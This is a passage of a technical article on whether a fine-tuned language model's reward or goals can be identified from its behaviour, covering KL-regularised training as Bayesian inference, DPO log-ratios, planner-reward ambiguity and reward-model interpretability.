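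Korbak and colleagues also argue that reward maximisation doesn't explain why this kind of training works. Without the KL penalty, the optimal model would give only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward were perfect and training explored every possibility. Conversely, Generative Distributional Control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence from a target distribution. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning.

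One can still write J as an average reward, but only with r′ = r − β log(π/π_ref), which changes with the policy. In the running example, r′ equals 0.456 for all three responses once training reaches the optimum, so a model that pursued r′ would have no reason to prefer one response to another.

The equivalence is exact, but it relates two descriptions of the same distribution, so it can't show which one matches how the model works internally. The argument about Generative Distributional Control concerns why training succeeds, not what the finished model does. Korbak and colleagues also call their account preliminary, and it doesn't explain, for example, why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

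Real training only approaches this posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training at a chosen divergence.

If the Bayesian description fits, the trained model is still predicting text, but on the assumption that the text would score highly. This doesn't rule out goals, because if most high-scoring text comes from authors who are trying to achieve something, predicting it well may require modeling their aims.

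### What a true posterior identifies

In the account of Korbak and colleagues, the evidence can be any function of the response. Ortega makes a stronger assumption, that prompts y, responses x and signals z all belong to one joint probability distribution, and that the trained policy is exactly the distribution of x given y and z. He shows that

**log[ P(x|y,z) / P(x|y) ] = (1/β) [ r_z(x|y) + V(x,y,z) − V(y,z) ].**

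Here r_z(x|y) is the reward for the response, V(x,y,z) is the value of the finished outcome, and V(y,z) is the soft value before the model responds. The left-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the signal, which measures how strongly each is evidence for the other.

In the filter example, the signal is that the output passed. C is 4.68 times as common among the outputs that pass as among all outputs, because it passes 4.68 times as often as the average output. The log-ratio reward of C is the logarithm of 4.68, which is 1.544. So in this case the "reward" measures evidence, and Ortega concludes that such payoffs cannot be chosen independently of beliefs.

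The posterior identifies only the whole quantity in square brackets, up to an unknown constant for each context. Moving any amount from a response's reward to the value of its outcome leaves the policy unchanged.

Ortega adds a further condition, that values depend on what is known and not on the order in which it became known. It follows that

r_z(x|y) − V(y,z) = r_x(z|y) − V(x,y),

where r_x(z|y) is the reward for the signal when the response is already known. Someone who has chosen the rewards for responses is therefore no longer free to choose the rewards for signals.

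This is consistent with the result of Won and colleagues that a suitable event always exists, because a single update can always be a true posterior, but a set of updates often can't be. Suppose a signal has only two possible values, and the models trained for each of them both give C a probability above 5%. They can't both be posteriors of the running example's reference, because a prior must equal the average of its posteriors, weighted by the probability of each signal. Ordinary reward training doesn't enforce this equality.

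### The log-ratio as information

Won and colleagues interpret the ratio π/π_ref as the information that would turn the reference model π_ref into the model π. They define the differential information distribution as the distribution of responses after updating a uniform prior on that information, and prove that it equals π/π_ref rescaled to sum to one. In the running example, its probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, which match the policy that the same reward would produce from a uniform reference.

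They then describe a case where a set of preferences contains this information. Suppose the preferred responses come from π_ref and the rejected ones from another model, π_l. If π_ref/π_l is proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β, where π* is the target policy, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with β log(π*/π_ref) as the reward. With enough data to cover every response, preference training then recovers π* if and only if the reward has the form β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant.

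DPO can produce the running example's log-ratios without preferences or scores from any person or reward model. Suppose β = 1 and the rejected responses come from a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.928, 0.064 and 0.008. As in *The Alignment Auditor*, the label on each pair records only which model wrote which response. DPO on these pairs would produce the same trained policy as before, with probabilities of 0.507, 0.259 and 0.234, and therefore the same log-ratios.

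Won and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the differential information in UltraFeedback at between 464 and 696 nats, depending on β, compared with less than 375 for the reference model. They suggest that high entropy is typical of complex, many-sided preferences. But it doesn't imply many goals, because a single simple aim such as politeness also favours a vast number of responses. They describe their general argument about entropy as qualitative.

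### Goals and ways of pursuing them

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a similar problem in people. What a person does depends on what they want and on how they go about getting it, including their biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann represent how a person pursues what they want by a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. A planner p and a reward R fit a person's behaviour, given by the policy π, if p(R) = π.

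Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output π. In the running example, each of these pairs leads to the same trained model:

| Planner | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| Multiply the true reference by exp(r) and rescale | 0, 1, 2 |
| Multiply the true reference by exp(−r) and rescale | 0, −1, −2 |
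| Multiply a uniform reference by exp(r) and rescale | −0.679, −1.353, −1.451 |
| Ignore the reward and output 0.507, 0.259, 0.234 | 0, 0, 0 |

The joint ambiguity of reference and reward is a special case of the ambiguity between planner and reward, since the reference is part of the planner. Observing the agent in more environments can remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping, but it doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

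A natural response is to choose the simplest pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more lines turn π into one of three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with zero reward everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
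- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair can be. Simplicity also can't separate a pair from its negative, which has the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward, because the negative adds only two minus signs to the description. Both results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly.

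Armstrong and Mindermann further conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support the conjecture with qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between and within cultures about what is rational. For a neural network, the weights are already a program for π, so the pair with zero reward needs almost no code beyond them.

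The choice between such pairs doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict the agent. A forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares them to two physical theories that make identical predictions. The choice does matter to someone who wants to act on the reward. In the table, rewards of 0, −1 and −2 explain the trained model perfectly, but training the reference model on them in the usual way would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.928, 0.064 and 0.008, the opposite of what the developers wanted.

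### Adding assumptions or other evidence

The most common response is to assume that agents are noisily rational, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This assumption excludes planners that ignore or reverse the reward, but it fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake, because the method infers that they wanted the result. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that addresses this by inferring particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. They call a more flexible method, which starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic errors, a promising first try.

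Another idea is that apparent mistakes are optimal for an agent with limited computing power in the environment that shaped it. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false. Applying the same argument to a language model would assume that the model's goals match its training reward, which is the question at issue.

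They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they probably share such assumptions, but observation alone can't supply them.

Trained models offer evidence that human behaviour lacks, because their developers know the algorithm that turned the reward into a policy. This algorithm is a planner in the sense of Theorem 1, so training records can settle which reward the developers used. The records don't show what kind of planner, if any, exists inside the finished model, because the training algorithm changes the weights and then stops running.

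### Training rewards, summary rewards and internal goals

"The model's reward" can refer to three different things. The training reward is the function that the developers used. A summary reward, such as a log-ratio, describes how the model's behaviour changed. An internal goal is something that the finished model represents and uses to choose its outputs. Suppose the training reward is the score from a judge that favours long answers. The summary reward might also favour cheerful openings, if these became more common by accident. The model might have no internal goal, only many habits that happen to score well.

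The best evidence about the training reward is the code and records. Without them, one can ask how the model would have behaved after training on a different reward. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, treat many decisions in model development as causal questions of this kind. They also warn that more data may not help. For example, if the only available scores come from a judge biased towards length, more scores will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

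Discussing safety audits, Frauen and colleagues observe that a model's behaviour may not identify its objective, and that one can treat reward discovery as Bayesian partial identification. An auditor would then report all the rewards that remain plausible and the assumptions that rule out the others.

A log-ratio with the starting model compares training on this reward with no training, so it doesn't by itself isolate the effect of choosing this reward. If training on any reward would have made the answers 20% shorter, the log-ratio includes that shortening, even though the choice of reward didn't cause it.

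*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) varies the reward in controlled experiments and checks which of several candidate algorithms the trained model most resembles. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to optimal planning, while rewarding single steps produced behaviour closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. This is good evidence that the reward affects how a model acts. But a step reward designed to preserve the outcome objective also produced behaviour like optimal planning, so an outsider couldn't tell from that resemblance which of the two rewards the developers had used.

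A reward that summarises behaviour needs only behavioural evidence, and the natural test is whether it predicts behaviour on new prompts. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* produces such summaries by showing a language model how responses change over training and asking what the trained model "appears to be optimizing for". The instructions allow any trait with a clear trend, including one that gets worse. They also presuppose that the model is optimising something, so an answer such as "writes longer responses" doesn't show whether length is an aim or a side effect.

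Evidence for an internal goal has to come from inside the model, and a pattern of activity that correlates with reward is not enough. Researchers could look for a representation of the supposed goal, alter it, and check whether the model's choices change as expected. This test would be most useful on prompts where the goal and the model's habits would lead to different responses.

*reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying how reward models compute their scores. A linear head produces the score, so researchers know exactly where it appears. Yet in two production reward models, altering the components that seemed to contribute most to the score did not reliably change it the most. A language model has no single output that corresponds to this score, so finding a goal inside one is probably harder.
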